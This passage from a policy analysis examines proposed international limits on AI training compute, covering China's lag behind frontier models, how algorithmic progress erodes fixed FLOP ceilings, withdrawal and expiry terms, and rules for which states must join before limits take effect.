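The estimated gap between a model and the frontier can depend a lot on how it is measured. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored nearly 8 points more. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so measuring the gap by that difference in scores would put it between six and seven months.

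Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a more dramatic change, citing a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap on one benchmark, LiveBench, shrank from 15% to 3% during 2026. A percentage is hard to convert into months, though, and scores tend to bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to widen, possibly to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs.

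Four to eight months is a reasonable working range for China's lag. The range covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer on either side may have a better model in private.

### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

Several Chinese models have scored high on Epoch AI's capability index with surprisingly little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in training. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have banned GPT-4 but allowed a far more capable model nearly three years later. Grok 4, released in 2025, scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 with perhaps 86 times as much compute, although Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

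Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a given capability needs each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to 60. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, the bottom of this range.

How quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls determines how long inspectors could enforce a limit at all. Under the MIRI draft, anyone may keep a cluster of 16 H100s without monitoring. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips can perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today could be trained on that cluster in 90 days after about five years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, three years if it falls sixfold, and 16 months if it falls sixtyfold.

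The limit also has to cover post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024, while pre-training, the initial training on general text, falls from 67% to 7%. A ceiling on pre-training alone would leave most of the two companies' compute unrestricted.

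### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists fifteen developments that could prevent governments from imposing limits later, even if they all wanted to, and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He thinks governments could still overcome companies' lobbying or a rival's refusal to admit inspectors, but would find it difficult to track chips again after they had spread widely. He rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

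He emphasizes that model so heavily because running one is much easier than training it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run the trained model. A government also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, because developers make many copies during training and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A limit therefore has to take effect before anyone trains such a model.

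Barnett names four trends that could close the window, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Trend | What supports it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips are spreading | Records of sales and smuggling, and growing numbers of chips in smaller countries | How many untracked chips would be too many |
| Developers are learning to train across distant sites | Published research from large companies and small groups | Whether anyone could hide a frontier run this way |
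| AI systems are taking over AI research | Companies' stated aims and researchers' expectations | How much this will speed up progress |
| Models are becoming more capable | Years of benchmark results | When a model becomes catastrophically dangerous |

The spread of chips is the best-supported threat to a limit, and estimates of chip smuggling into China add to the evidence. But most computing power is still in a few large data centres, and Barnett thinks governments can track new chips fairly easily while so few factories make them. Distributed training is a more speculative threat, and governments could respond by restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled developer might evade these measures.

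Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. This is a strong argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as registering chips, which are mostly what he recommends. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ceiling, which would impose a large burden if the danger turned out to be distant.

He also warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. An agreement that announces its later stages years in advance would give them time to do so.

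### An outsider that starts at a tenth of the limit

Suppose members stop at 10^25 FLOP, and an outsider's largest run so far used 10^24 FLOP. If the outsider's largest run grows fivefold each year, the outsider reaches the members' limit in log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years. If it grows twofold each year, the outsider takes log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.3 years.

Both growth rates are assumptions. Fivefold growth is a little faster than the frontier's pace over the past decade, while twofold growth might describe a country that struggles to buy chips. Neither describes China, where Kimi K2.5's training compute was already more than half the limit and there are enough chips to exceed it many times over.

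The next table accounts for better algorithms by showing how much compute a developer would need today to match the best model that a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow later. The yearly gains of three and six times are also assumptions, both from the lower part of Barnett's range.

| Years after the limit starts | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
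| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

At sixfold gains, three years are enough to turn the strictest limit that most proposals contemplate into one looser than 10^27 is today.

These gains do not change when the outsider overtakes the members, provided that both sides have the same algorithms. But the MIRI draft would also ban research on better algorithms. If members obeyed that ban and the outsider continued its research, its effective compute would grow by both factors at once:

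| Yearly growth of the outsider's compute | Both sides improve their algorithms | Only the outsider improves, threefold | Only the outsider improves, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 1.3 years | 11 months |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 10 months | 8 months |

The same thing happens if members continue their research but lower the ceiling each year to hold capability steady. A limit that lets capability rise slowly can last longer with a developer outside it, but it gives less protection against a catastrophe. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. If so, members cannot avoid this conflict for long unless they also slow the outsider.

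### Finke's five years and four months

Finke considers how members should end or loosen a limit. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, and that the outsiders have much less capacity to develop frontier AI, though enough to matter. He expects members to press all these outsiders to join, but wants terms that work even if some refuse.

One review of eight earlier agreements found that none says what success would end the treaty. The review therefore compares seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit. It rates each on how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily members could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and how well it has worked before.

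| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
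| Members write the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy most important, followed by sovereignty. His "medium" rating for the accuracy of an incident-free period seems generous. As he points out, a quiet period under the limit is weak evidence of what would happen without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Progress on safety is a better test, but researchers do not agree on how much would be enough.

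He therefore recommends putting the limit in place first and writing the conditions later. Members would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The agreement would run for five years. If members still had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

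If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP would after five years allow models that take 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP to train today, so members would have to lower the limit several times during that period. Letting the limit expire after five years also favours whoever wants to resume training. If an extension needed everyone's consent, any one of the 33 members could end the limit by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. Drafters could also reverse the default, as the Montreal Protocol did, so that the limit continued unless members voted to end it.

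A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, though companies plan to take at least 12 months to build the largest sites, of about a gigawatt. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train when the data centre was ready.

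The MIRI draft requires a member to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. Suppose an outsider starts building on 1 January, finishes in four months and then trains for 90 days, so that it has its model at the end of July. A member that gave four months' notice on 1 January could also have a model by then. With twelve months' notice, it would finish the following March, eight months later, and only if it still had its chips, which the MIRI draft would require it to give up before leaving.

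The difference comes from how each plan would deal with the outsider. Finke assumes members may be unable to stop the outsider and must be free to keep up. Scher and colleagues would have members stop it, by force if necessary, and worry more that a departing member could start a race. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Even four months may be too long under a low ceiling. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200 H100s, which an outsider could install in an existing building within weeks. Finke acknowledges that smaller sites could take less time to build.

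### Four stages under three accession rules

An agreement might have four stages, each starting a year after the one before. In the first year, members report their chips and planned training runs. In the second, they admit inspectors to large data centres. A high limit of 10^27 FLOP takes effect in the third year, and a lower limit of 10^25 in the fourth. Reporting and monitoring don't restrict training, so they start with whichever states have joined. The accession rule applies only to the two limits.

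The example tests three rules: one with no condition, one that requires both the United States and China to join, and one that requires members to hold 85% of the world's AI compute. It uses Epoch AI's compute shares of 72% for the United States, 10% for China and 18% for everyone else.

| Accession rule for the limits | If China refuses | If the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both limits start, and China may overtake the members | Both limits start, but most frontier training continues |
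| United States and China named | Reporting and monitoring continue without limits | Reporting and monitoring continue without limits |
| Members hold 85% of compute | Both limits start if other outsiders hold no more than 5% | The limits cannot start |

With no condition attached, the lower limit would take effect even if China refused to join. If American progress stopped when the high limit began and Chinese progress continued as before, Chinese models would catch up in about seven months, five months before the lower limit started. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because American developers could still improve their algorithms and Chinese developers would have less to copy. But even a 14-month lead, the longest in Epoch AI's data, would run out soon after the lower limit began.

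An escalator clause helps during the third year, because members would very probably find a site large enough to break the high limit by using satellites. They could then raise their own ceiling if they also had evidence of the training run itself. A site with 3,200 chips would be enough to break the lower limit, and members might never find it. The clause also would not apply if China stayed below 10^27 FLOP and overtook the members with better algorithms. Drafters could add a trigger based on tests of China's released models, but China could keep its best model secret.

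A review date could keep members from moving to the lower limit after they have lost their lead. It would have to fall within about four months of the high limit, the shortest gap Epoch AI has measured, rather than at the end of the year. Members should also decide beforehand how large a lead is enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Unless the agreement specifies a number, a government that dislikes the limit could always call its lead too small.

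If the United States refuses to join, the members hold at most 28% of the world's compute. They gain experience with inspections, but the limit is high and restrains few of the developers it was meant for. China would have little reason to stay, and an escalator clause would release it from the limit as soon as an American company exceeded 10^27 FLOP. A review date would let the other members return to monitoring without breaking the agreement.

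If a limit takes effect only after named states such as China join, China can block it by refusing. American developers then keep their lead because no limit binds them, but nobody slows down. An escalator clause makes no difference because there is no limit to loosen. China can also use the delay to stockpile chips, as Barnett warns, and would then be harder to restrain if it joined.

The most important provision is a review date. If China had not ratified the treaty one year after the planned start, the states that had ratified could vote to begin the high limit without it, with an escalator clause. China could then delay the limit by a year but not block it permanently, though it would also face less pressure to join. The United States could keep some of that pressure by insisting on its own veto over the vote, but the limit might then never start.

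If the United States refuses, the same vote achieves little, because it can only start a limit that leaves out most frontier training.

If the limits start only when states holding 85% of computing power have joined, they can start without China, because the other states hold 90%. But any state or group with more than 5% could then block them by also staying out, so China's refusal would create new vetoes, as the American refusal did under Kyoto. If nobody uses a veto, the limits start and the members are as exposed to China as they would be with no condition, so they need the same escalator clause and early review. If the United States refuses, the limits can't start, and a review date helps only if members may lower the threshold.

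A threshold of 95% would give China a veto too, but that veto might not last. If export controls held back China's growth until its share fell to 4%, the other states would hold 96% and could start without it. China would still have all the chips it has now, enough to break either limit. A review that updated the shares would make this worse, because it would record China's smaller share and so remove its veto.

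Breaking a limit takes a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world total they represent. About 2% of the world's AI compute is enough to break the higher limit in 90 days, and about 0.02% is enough to break the lower one. No realistic threshold could require every state with that much compute to join.

Smaller outsiders would still need years to overtake the members, who could keep using the models they had trained under the high limit. An outsider starting at 10^24 FLOP would need about two and a half years to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP if its compute grew fivefold and its algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. If its compute only doubled each year, it would need almost four years. Members could adopt the lower limit before such a country joined, and a yearly review would give them time to respond by offering it terms or cutting off its chips.
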